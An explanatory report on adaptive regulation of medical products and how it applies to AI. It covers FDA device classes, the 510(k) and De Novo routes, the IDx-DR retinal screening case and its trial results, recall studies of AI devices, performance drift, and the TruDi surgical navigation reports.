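# Adaptive regulation in medicine as a model for regulating software and AI

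## How medical products are regulated, and what makes regulation adaptive

Adaptive regulation means rules that vary with a product's risk and the evidence about it, or that regulators plan to revise as evidence arrives. Many of the best-documented examples come from medicine. In the United States, the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review a new drug or high-risk medical device before a company may sell it. The FDA requires years of trials for a heart drug but very little for an elastic bandage. People who want governments to oversee AI often point to this system. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, gathered public comments on how to hold AI systems accountable, several commenters offered the FDA as a model, and one proposed risk classes for AI like those for medical devices, according to NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation*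 (2024).

### Why medicine requires permission before sale

Both laws behind the American system followed injuries to patients. Before 1962, a manufacturer could sell a new drug unless the FDA moved to stop it within 60 days, and did not have to show that the drug worked. Then thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it for sale in the United States because the safety data were insufficient. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* recounts that the company had nonetheless given the drug to 1,200 American physicians. The agency linked it to 17 births of deformed infants there.

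Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962. Manufacturers now had to prove effectiveness in adequate and well-controlled clinical studies and wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. Previously, they could sell it if the FDA did not object. The law also required the FDA to review the effectiveness of drugs it had allowed since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984, FDA reviewers had completed 98 percent of that work and found about a third of the drugs ineffective. Those drugs had stayed on the market through years of ordinary use, which is a strong argument for testing before sale. Approval regulation requires such testing and lets a regulator refuse release based on the results. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell have set out conditions under which it might suit AI.

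Congress passed a law specifically for medical devices, the Medical Device Amendments, in 1976. A government study known as the Cooper Committee report had recommended a separate approach for devices, with three regulatory categories. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the uterus, then gave Congress a reason to act (Tarver, 2026, *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*). RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, puts the reported injuries from the Shield in the thousands. Fifty years later, the law still provides the basic structure for device regulation.

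### Devices: three classes and three routes

Every device maker must meet the general controls, unless the FDA has exempted the device from some of them. These require the maker to register with the agency, list its products, follow good manufacturing practice, label honestly and report injuries. They are the only controls for class I devices, such as elastic bandages and manual toothbrushes, most of which need no review before sale. A powered wheelchair is in class II, where the FDA adds special controls written for that type of device. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* lists performance standards, patient registries, special labeling and particular data before sale as examples of special controls. An implanted pacemaker is in class III and needs premarket approval. *How is My Medical Device Classified?*, a training talk by Piermatteo, puts 35 percent of devices in class I, 53 percent in class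 II and 9 percent in class III, with the rest unclassified. Small differences between products can change their class. For example, a manual stethoscope is in class I, but an electronic one is in class II.

A device's class depends on both its risk and how much the FDA knows about controlling that risk. Under the statute, which FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) reproduces, a device belongs in class II when general controls are insufficient and the agency knows enough to write special controls. It belongs in class III when the agency lacks that knowledge and the device sustains life, is very important for preventing impaired health, or may pose an unreasonable risk. A device can therefore be in class III partly because too little is known to say which controls would make it safe. The law lets the FDA move a whole device type to another class when new information warrants it, a power that the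 Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) describes as part of the 1976 design.

Most devices that need review before sale take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before marketing and argues that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ, but the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be at least as safe and effective as the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device and places it in the predicate's class. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, put the share of reviewed devices that take this route at about 98 percent and defended it as right for most of them.

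Comparing a new device with one already on the market takes relatively little work, and it makes sense for a slightly better infusion pump. But when each device is compared only with an earlier one, small differences can add up over a chain of devices. *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2022) gives the example of Arterys Oncology DL, an AI program that helps doctors diagnose liver and lung cancer. The FDA cleared it in 2018. Its chain of predicates goes back to heart-imaging software cleared in 1998, and from there to devices on sale before 1976. The clearance decision doesn't include information about clinical validation, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone tested the program on patients.

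The law automatically puts a device with no predicate in class III, however harmless it may be. De Novo classification lets the maker ask for a lower class. At first a maker could use it only after failing to show equivalence through a 510(k), but since 2012 a maker that finds no suitable predicate can apply directly (FDA, *Device Classification Under Section 513(f)(2)(De Novo)*). The applicant recommends class I or II and, for class II, proposes special controls that would make the device acceptably safe. If the FDA grants the request, it publishes a new classification regulation that includes any special controls. The device may then serve as a predicate for others (FDA, *De Novo Classification Request*), so the decision also sets requirements for later devices of the same type. If the FDA declines, the device stays in class III and the maker may not sell it.

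Premarket approval is the most demanding of the three routes. According to FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, the maker must supply valid scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. That evidence generally includes at least one prospective trial, which enrolls patients and then follows them. The maker cannot rely on a predicate's evidence. "Authorization" means permission by any of the three routes.

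### Drugs: trials, application and duties after approval

New drugs are not sorted into such classes. They all go through the same sequence of steps, whatever they are for, and the FDA adjusts its requirements within it. Before giving a drug to people, the company files an investigational new drug application with its animal data, manufacturing information and study plans. The FDA then has 30 days to let the trials begin or impose a clinical hold, for example because participants would face unreasonable risk.

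Trials usually run in three phases, for which FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives typical sizes:

- Phase I takes several months and 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, and establishes what dose the body tolerates. Cancer drugs are an exception, since researchers test them in patients with the cancer from the start.
- Phase II gives the drug to as many as several hundred people with the disease, over a period of months to two years. It yields more safety data and helps researchers design the next phase.
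- Phase III enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years, and is meant to show whether the drug benefits them.

About 70 percent of drugs get through phase I, a third of those get through phase II, and 25 to 30 percent of those get through phase III. Six or seven of every hundred drugs that start phase I therefore get through all three.

The company then compiles its results in a new drug application. The FDA reviews whether the drug is safe and effective for the proposed use, whether the labeling is appropriate, and whether the manufacturing is sound (Congressional Research Service, *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*). For decades the agency generally expected two large controlled trials. In February 2026 its leaders changed the default to one such trial plus confirmatory evidence, which might come from laboratory work on the drug's mechanism or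 from related drugs. The second trial had guarded against false positives, as *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) explains. If a drug does nothing, one trial has a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly favoring it. The chance that two independent trials both do so is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000.

Prasad and Makary argue that biological knowledge now provides much of the confirmation that a second trial used to provide, and that repeating a badly designed trial would not fix its flaws. They keep the option of asking for more evidence when a drug's mechanism is unclear or a trial measures only a substitute for real benefit. The FDA's own figures give some reason for caution, since most drugs that enter phase III go no further, and these too had promising science behind them (though some stop for reasons other than lack of effect). Al-Faruque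 (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior FDA officials also objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

Companies still have duties after a drug is approved. A trial of 3,000 people will probably include no case of a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000, so some harms can be found only in general use. Manufacturers must report serious side effects, and they generally need the FDA's permission before changing a drug's formulation, labeling or strength. The FDA's *Step 5*, the guide's part on drugs already on sale, also covers inspections and Sentinel, a surveillance system that searches health records and insurance claims for signs of safety problems. Companies may also run further studies. Many of these are voluntary commitments, but the law requires some, notably studies to confirm the benefit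 of drugs that the FDA approved early, according to NCATS's *Assist With Monitoring Safety*, a guide from a US medical research center. These activities are called postmarket monitoring, and devices have their own version.

### Three things called adaptive

Writers on regulation use "adaptive" for at least three practices, which can exist without one another.

Tiering by risk means requiring more of riskier products. The standard example is the FDA's device classes, which the agency uses to decide how much to require of each type of device. A tiered system can be quite rigid. If the tiers and their contents stayed the same for fifty years, the FDA would still require more of a pacemaker than of a bandage, but its requirements would not reflect anything learned in that time.

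Regulation also adapts by fitting the evidence required to the product. Two drugs may meet the same legal standard, proof of effectiveness, with different studies. Prasad and Makary point out that in some fields, including cancer, most approvals have rested on a single trial. They also cite imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts, before anyone had shown that it lengthened lives. National death rates later supported the decision. Devices for rare diseases, where a large trial may be impossible, have a separate route to market through a humanitarian exemption.

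The last and most ambitious of the three is revising the rules themselves as knowledge grows. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, tried to find out how often American regulators do this. They used the term "planned adaptation" only for programs in which the government had committed in advance to re-examine a policy from scratch and someone was making a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-examination.

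Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to review their old rules, which should have produced many candidates, but only Bush's 90-day review of 1992 left a public record of what the agencies did. A summary of the reports from that review covered nearly 40 agencies and yielded 11 candidates. Administrative lawyers and agency staff suggested 12 more, and nine government-wide initiatives brought the total to 32.

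The researchers then checked whether each initiative had taken place and had substantively changed rules. More than half failed this test. Six of those were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and nobody could confirm that any of them had led to a review. Some of the remaining initiatives changed rules without collecting evidence on how the old ones had worked, while others collected evidence but did not lead to any changes. For instance, the federal highway safety agency published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where the agency had used one to adjust a rule.

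Five programs survived: air quality standards, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for humans and for animals. Air quality came closest to the ideal. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review the science behind each standard every five years, and for airborne particles it also funded a ten-year research program timed to inform the upcoming reviews. As studies showed that smaller particles did more of the harm, the agency moved its standard from visible smoke to particles under 10 micrometers, and later to particles under 2.5. The agency still ran late, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits.

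McCray and colleagues call drug safety a "weak form" of planned adaptation. The FDA collected reports of harm after approval and could act on them, but the reports depended on busy physicians, who had to suspect a drug they had prescribed and then take the time to report it. The system also provided little information about how well a drug worked in practice or about its unapproved uses. After the painkiller Vioxx turned out to have serious side effects, the Institute of Medicine proposed in 2006 that the FDA review everything known about each new drug once it had been on sale for five years. Drug safety is among the five partly because of that proposal and partly because of what the FDA was already doing.

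The survey's count of five is a minimum because the search was informal and confined to the United States. The survey also did not measure whether adaptive programs produce better results than fixed ones. Its explanation of why adaptive programs are rare is still persuasive. Agencies worry about enforcing a rule that they may soon soften, about seeming to reverse themselves, and about the cost of reopening old files. Companies may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that disrupts their plans. In the prominent cases, the pressure for revision came from outside the agency, usually from Congress. Reeve Bull acknowledges in *Regulatory Trial and Error*, published in The Regulatory Review, that some stability has value in itself because people need to plan. The counterargument is that if everyone assumes a decision is permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for research that might show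 it was wrong.

### The trouble with software

None of the 23 agency programs on that list dealt with medical devices, which are the medical products that now contain software. A drug's active molecule doesn't change after approval, so the trial evidence still applies to the product on sale ten years later. But within weeks, a software maker may replace the version that the FDA reviewed.

How serious this is depends on how the software changes. A locked model gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. The maker may retrain it on new data, but it then tests the result and releases it as a distinct product, which a regulator can in principle examine. Frequent updates make this difficult because some changes to a marketed device require a new 510(k), which the maker must file at least 90 days before sale. A company with a significant improvement every month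 would have the second and third ready before the waiting period for the first ended. It could release improvements in batches, but patients would have the older version in the meantime.

A continuously learning model changes during use, through a process that its maker has defined but may have fully automated. It might adjust itself after every thousand scans, without a scheduled release or a submission to the regulator. If copies in different hospitals learn from their own patients, they may also diverge from each other. Review before sale can cover the starting point and the learning process, but patients may receive outputs that differ from those the reviewers saw. *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* adds that expected changes that seem harmless individually can add up to an unexpected divergence. Its proposed remedies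 include an agreed list of changes that makers may make without a new review, regular audits against measures chosen at the time of authorization, and authorizations that expire after a set period, such as five years. The FDA has since adopted a measure similar to the first, the predetermined change control plan, which lists a device's permitted future changes at the time of authorization.

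## IDx-DR: how a new kind of AI device was given a risk class

An AI device needs a risk class before anyone can decide how to handle its updates. IDx-DR shows how the FDA chooses one when no similar product exists. The program checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. Its model was locked, so the FDA did not have to address software that learns in use.

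Treatment works best when doctors find retinopathy early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as they should, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). IDx, the company Abràmoff founded, wanted its software to move screening into the primary care office. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye with one specific camera, the Topcon NW400, and sends them to a server. If the images are good enough, the doctor learns either that the software has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not and the patient should be screened again in 12 months (Retinal Physician, *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*).

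### Why it had no predicate, and why it went into class II

Programs that helped doctors read medical images were already on sale in 2018, but none gave a screening decision without a doctor reading the image. IDx therefore had no predicate with the same intended use, and the law put its product in class III by default. The company asked for De Novo classification on January 12, 2018, and the FDA granted it 89 days later.

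Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a page in a consultancy's device database, reproduces the FDA's decision summary. The agency identified three risks: false alarms, missed disease, and operators who fail to take usable pictures. It listed measures to reduce each, such as clinical testing, operator training and warnings on the label. It was most concerned about missed disease, because a patient might go untreated. But it reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening would probably catch missed cases, and that some of these patients would see an eye specialist that year anyway. A false alarm would only send someone to an exam that guidelines already recommend once a year.

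This argument for class II is sensible because it shows how known controls could contain each risk. But it relies on follow-up care, and IDx-DR exists because many people with diabetes skip their eye exams. Those patients are the least likely to have a second exam that corrects a wrong result.

### What the special controls require

The FDA's decision created a new device type, the "retinal diagnostic software device", with six special controls. eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, a continuously updated online copy of the regulation, lists them. Some refer to a test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

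1. The maker must document the software fully, including its algorithms, the camera specifications it needs, its cybersecurity process, and its safeguards against failures that could produce a wrong report.
2. The maker must supply clinical data gathered under the expected conditions of use. The data must cover sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive and negative results that are correct, all with confidence intervals where they apply, and must show how much results vary between operators and cameras.
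3. The maker must provide a training program on taking good images.
4. It must also test whether that training improves what users do.
5. A written protocol must state how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under IDx's protocol, a change of that size requires a new 510(k) before release.
6. The label must report the clinical results and describe the patients tested. It must also warn users not to screen for other diseases and tell them that patients still need follow-up care.

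The fifth control is an early and modest way to handle updates. It specifies when a maker must return to the FDA but, unlike a predetermined change control plan, does not authorize any changes in advance.

The second control specifies what makers must measure but sets no minimum score. A future device could meet this requirement with a well-run study and mediocre results, and the FDA would have to rely on the comparison with a predicate device to refuse it.

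The regulation also describes this type of device as software with "an adaptive algorithm", although IDx had locked the model before its trial. For that reason, *When Learning Is Continuous* (2021), a chapter on the regulation of medical AI, expresses doubt that the trial tested the product's capacity to learn at all.

### The trial

IDx paid for the trial and designed it with advice from the FDA on the endpoints and statistics. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had to attest that they had never photographed an eye, and received four hours of training. A contractor locked the software and denied IDx access to the system and the results until the data were final.

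After each IDx-DR result, a certified photographer took a second set of images with better equipment, covering more than twice as much of the retina. A separate scan measured the retina's thickness. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded eye images for major trials, scored the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's answers. A patient counted as having the disease if the worse eye showed macular edema (swelling of the central retina) or more than mild retinopathy.

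The researchers could compare the two verdicts for 819 patients:

| | Disease, according to the reading center | No disease, according to the reading center |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR positive | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR negative | 25 | 556 |

The software correctly identified 173 of the 198 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent, and 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5 percent. About 96 percent of negative results were correct, but only 73 percent of positive ones were. The practices had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. After correcting for this, Abràmoff and colleagues put specificity at 90.7 percent.

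The system's estimated sensitivity and specificity exceeded the preset targets of 85 percent and 82.5 percent, but the formal statistical test used lower thresholds. It required the company to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so a true sensitivity of 75 percent is very unlikely, but 83 percent, which is below the target, is quite possible. The specificity result was comfortably above even the 82.5 percent target.

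The analysis excluded another 73 patients who completed the procedures, 40 because the reading center could not fully grade their images and 33 because IDx-DR could not. If the software had been wrong about all 40 patients without full reading-center grades, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent.

A nearly identical version had reached 97 percent sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to novice photographers, a more demanding reference standard and less selective recruitment of patients. A regulator who had accepted the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 cases in 100, but in primary care it missed about 13. This gap is a good reason for the FDA to insist on testing under the conditions of use. Even so, the software compared well with eye doctors examining patients directly, who in earlier studies had average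 sensitivities of 33, 34 and 73 percent against the same grading scale. The trial measured only accuracy and did not follow patients to see whether screening saved anyone's sight.

### What later products had to prove

Once the FDA had created the category, other makers could use the 510(k) route. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight authorizations in the category up to July 2026: the original De Novo decision and seven clearances, shared among four companies. The first clearance went to Eyenuk's EyeArt in August 2020. According to Innolitics, EyeArt had a broader claimed use than IDx-DR because it also detects the advanced forms of the disease that threaten vision.

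The newest entrant is iPredict-DR, which the FDA cleared in July 2026. Its maker, iHealthScreen, named a 2021 version of IDx-DR as the predicate. The two products have the same intended use, but iPredict-DR works with a different camera, and its users need at most half an hour of training. Much of the published summary is a table that compares the products feature by feature. Under "technological principle", it lists them as equivalent because both use deep learning to analyze retinal images. That similarity is almost no evidence that the two networks make the same mistakes, so clinical tests have to show whether they do. For those tests, iHealthScreen followed the special controls and the methods used for the predicate, according to the summary.

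AEYE Health faced a similar task when it sought clearance for its program AEYE-DS with a handheld camera. The predicate was an earlier version of AEYE-DS, so the company could have argued that only the camera was new. Instead, it ran two new prospective studies, with 317 and 362 patients, novice operators and an independent reading center. The FDA's 2024 clearance summary reports sensitivities of 92 and 93 percent and specificities of 94 and 89 percent. In the second study, only 53 percent of positive results were correct, a much lower share than in the IDx-DR trial. This is largely because about 12 percent of AEYE's patients had the disease, compared with almost a quarter of IDx's, and false alarms make up more of the positives when a disease is rarer. A buyer could not see this from sensitivity and specificity alone, so it helps that the special controls also require predictive values.

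Updates to existing products needed less new evidence. Eyenuk compared EyeArt v2.2.0 with v2.1.0 by reanalyzing data from 655 participants in an earlier trial, according to Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0*. For the 2021 version of IDx-DR, the summary on Innolitics refers readers to the 2018 decision for trial data. Reusing data saves money and avoids recruiting more patients, and it is reasonable for small changes. But several versions may then depend on one group of patients, and a maker who tests repeatedly on the same data can end up with software that works better for those patients than for new ones.

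### The international risk matrix

The FDA's class is one way to rank medical software. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of regulators that includes the FDA, has another. It crosses the seriousness of the patient's condition with the role that the software's output plays in care. *When Learning Is Continuous* reproduces the matrix, in which category IV has the greatest impact on patients:

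| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | II | I | I |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Critical | IV | III | II |

Software that analyzes brain images to decide on treatment for an acute stroke is in category IV. Software that analyzes optical images to suggest the next diagnostic step for astigmatism is in category I.

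Retinopathy fits the "serious" row because it can cause patients to lose their sight but usually leaves time to act. The choice of column is more debatable. Category III is the better fit because a patient with a negative result may not see a specialist for a year, and in the meantime the software's result is the diagnosis. The argument for category II is that IDx-DR only drives clinical management, since a specialist examines anyone it flags before treatment begins, but this applies only to positive results.

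IDx-DR would then be in the second-highest of four international categories and the middle one of three FDA classes. The two systems measure different things. The matrix ranks software only by how much depends on its output, whereas good special controls can keep a product for a serious disease in the FDA's class II. (The FDA returned to a two-axis grid in its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices.)

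Other governments classify diagnostic software differently. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), China's regulator puts most AI software that assists diagnosis in its own class III and requires clinical trials. The European Union puts diagnostic software in class IIa by default, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or threaten their life.

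### What class rules do well

The IDx-DR case is a good example of proportionate regulation. The FDA obtained a prospective trial and published a list of requirements, called special controls, without putting the product through premarket approval, and it decided in three months. It could then apply the same requirements to every competitor. PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground*, a digest of a 2025 order on a different type of software, notes that a product must meet its category's special controls to avoid automatic placement in class III.

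A device's risk class can also change as evidence builds up. In March 2026 the FDA (2026) moved two types of device for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, from class III to class II and wrote special controls for them.

Because the FDA classifies devices by intended use, it can start from the maker's written claim without having to work out how a neural network reaches its answers. The claim also limits what the maker may promise. IDx-DR looks only for retinopathy, and its label warns that it does not screen for glaucoma, which can also cause blindness. In the trial, 6 of the 11 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma received a negative result. The one adverse event report on FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for the category, from 2025, involved glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye. One report proves little, but it illustrates the limits of a warning, since a patient who hears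 that an eye test was negative may well conclude that their eyes are healthy.

### Drifting chains and crowded classes

*Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026), an article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, is the most thorough recent criticism of this system. Kim traces the predicates of WRDensity, an AI program for assessing breast density that the FDA cleared in 2020, back to 1991, which is as far back as the FDA's records go, and finds AI devices that were cleared by comparison with devices that contained no AI. iPredict-DR's chain of predicates, by contrast, soon leads back to a trial in 900 patients.

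Performance can still drift down from a good starting point. IDx's successor company, Digital Diagnostics, updated the program to v2.3 in 2022. The new version could give a result for 95.18 percent of patients, compared with 96.35 percent for v2.0, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. The loss is small, and v2.0 had been through a trial before the FDA reviewed it in 2018. But the next maker may choose v2.3 as its predicate. Five losses of this size in a row, counting this one, would bring the figure down to about 90.5 percent, and none of the five comparisons would look alarming. A minimum score in the special controls would prevent this, as would a rule that every new version be compared with the one from the original trial.

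Hardware can also change between versions. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes LumineticsGo, a handheld successor to IDx-DR that takes one image per eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. Digital Diagnostics did test it on new patients at eight primary care sites in 2023.

Kim also complains that one class holds very different risks. A program that analyzes snoring and one that assesses a stroke within six hours of its onset are both in class II. Each category within class II can have its own special controls, so two products in the class need not face the same tests, but Kim notes that many categories have no special controls. One of these contained the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software killed patients in the 1980s. The same category includes a clamp that holds a patient's head still.

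### Does AI belong among devices?

Kim further argues that AI is not a device in any useful sense. Congress wrote the 1976 law for physical objects, and an engineer can infer much about what a physical object does and how it might fail from its form. In the late 1980s the FDA extended the term to software because software works with hardware, and later to AI because AI works with software. But programmers design ordinary software piece by piece for a purpose, whereas a neural network acquires its function from data. Two networks with the same design can behave differently. In one study that Kim cites, researchers retrained the same language model several times, changing only the random starting values of its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points.

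If that is right, a 510(k) finding that two AI products have the same technological characteristics is nearly worthless. Kim counts 1,247 authorized AI devices, of which 1,195 came through the 510(k) route and only 16 were in class III. The five largest categories, which contain almost half of the devices, have no special controls relevant to AI. Kim also cites a review of 86 AI systems for radiology, 70 of which performed worse on data not used in their development. The proposed remedies are to reform the device rules, regulate medical AI as if it were a drug, or create a new FDA center for it.

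The retinal category is the best reply to Kim, who wants AI tested on patients because nobody can judge a neural network by inspecting it. The special controls for retinal software already require such testing, and the FDA imposed them under existing device law. AEYE's two studies came through the same 510(k) route that Kim describes as having "no requirements for testing, clinical or otherwise". That description fits many categories, but not retinal software. Kim concedes that at least one class II category has thorough controls relevant to AI. Classifying AI as a drug would add little, and it would bring in a system built for products that stay the same after approval.

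So the philosophical part of Kim's case is weaker than the practical part. The device law allows the FDA to demand the right evidence, but the agency has not used that power for most AI devices. It is writing some new categories, but slowly. A 2026 order, FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software*, created one for machine-learning products that come with a predetermined change control plan. In the second quarter of 2026, the agency authorized 86 AI devices, but only two came through De Novo classification and led to new categories, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). The other 84 entered existing categories, so the evidence behind them depends on what the FDA wrote into those categories, in some cases long before anyone submitted a neural network.

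## AI devices after clearance, and the software that is never reviewed

The FDA regulates retinal software more carefully than most medical AI, so the record of AI devices as a whole is a better test of the tiered system. By June 2026 the agency had authorized more than 1,500 of them, according to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, sorted the 952 entries on the FDA's list up to November 2024 by route:

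| Route | Entries | Median review time |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 925 | 134 days |
| De Novo | 23 | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | 4 | 349 days |

About three quarters of the entries were for radiology. Only 27 cited a registered clinical trial, but the true number may be higher because makers do not always list their trials.

### What makers disclose

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) is based on the public summaries of all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. All were class II devices, of which 159 went through the 510(k) route and nine through De Novo. About one in six had a predetermined change control plan.

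Makers reported both sensitivity and specificity for 49 of the devices, or 29 percent. They gave the sex of the test patients for 73 devices and their race or ethnicity for 26, or 15.5 percent. That last share is an improvement on the 3.6 percent that an earlier review found among the 692 devices authorized by 2023. Reporting race and ethnicity matters because a device's accuracy can vary between groups of patients. Almarie and colleagues cite a review of 11 studies of AI for heart disease, nine of which found significant differences between racial and ethnic groups.

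Missing results in a summary do not prove that the testing was incomplete, because the FDA sees the full submission, and because sensitivity and specificity mean little for software that sharpens images or measures an organ. But a hospital choosing between products has little to go on besides the summary, the maker's claims and any published studies. The FDA can fix this lack of information when it defines a device category, as it did for retinal software.

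More than a third of the predicates for the 2024 devices were not AI products. The typical predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, so problems had little time to appear before another maker relied on it.

### Recalls

In a recall, a maker removes a product from use or corrects it in place, for instance with new software. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6 percent. Errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function to 44. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which an algorithm alone is unlikely to create. The FDA's list includes CT scanners and ultrasound machines that contain some AI,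 so some of the recalls probably had nothing to do with the AI.

Makers issued 79 of the recalls, or 43 percent, within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues found that this was about double the share for all 510(k) devices. The comparison concerns the timing of recalls, not their frequency, and almost 97 percent of the AI devices had no recall in their first year. The recalls may also seem to cluster early partly because these products are so new. A device cleared in 2023 could only have had an early recall by the time of the study, whereas older kinds of device have had years to accumulate late ones.

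The most important finding for regulation is that devices with no reported clinical validation (tests on patients or patient data) had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This estimate is adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, and has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.7. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective testing, or issue clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data.

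A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices to August 2024 and found a weaker link. Devices with no information on clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of those with published studies, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

Researchers disagree on the number of recalled devices. Ren and colleagues counted 43, Lee and colleagues 60, and Zapotoczny and colleagues 136, all from nearly the same list. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm Lee and colleagues' figures. The recalls are also concentrated among publicly traded companies, which made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. These companies may rush products to market, as Lee and colleagues speculate,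 but they may also sell more units and have larger departments looking for faults. Testing on patients plausibly prevents some recalls, but these studies do not establish how many.

### Why nobody reports a slow decline

The FDA also collects reports of injuries and malfunctions in a public database. Each report describes an event, but a loss of accuracy may show up only across many patients.

Suppose a program that used to detect 90 of every 100 cases of a disease detects only 80 after a hospital buys a new scanner. For every 100 patients with the disease, ten more are wrongly told they do not have it. Their doctors may learn of the mistake months later or never. A doctor who does learn of one cannot tell whether it is one of the ten expected misses or one of the ten new ones. The program has not visibly broken, so there is no event to report. To notice the decline, someone has to compare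 the program's results with confirmed diagnoses for a large number of patients.

Engineers distinguish two causes of such a decline. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as with the new scanner. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the disease changes, for instance because a new treatment alters the early signs. Babic and others analyzed 943 adverse event reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. According to Afdideh and colleagues, they concluded that neither kind of change counts as an adverse event, and that the reporting system was "insufficient for properly assessing the safety and effectiveness" of these devices. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the FDA's device regime "strong" on accountability, partly because of this database. That rating seems generous, since the system cannot record these changes, which are one of the most likely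 ways for AI to fail.

Hospitals could detect some of these changes automatically. Afdideh and colleagues tested a statistical check that compares new patients' data with older data from one hospital. With batches of 500 patients, the check flagged every batch from a second hospital and gave no false alarms for batches from the first. With 25 patients it was much less reliable. The test compared two hospitals, which may differ more than one hospital does from year to year. The check also detects only covariate shift, a change in the model's inputs that does not always make it less accurate. To measure accuracy, someone still has to find out what was wrong with the patients.

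### TruDi: what adverse event reports can prove

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software. The device had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters investigation published in February 2026. The reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing.

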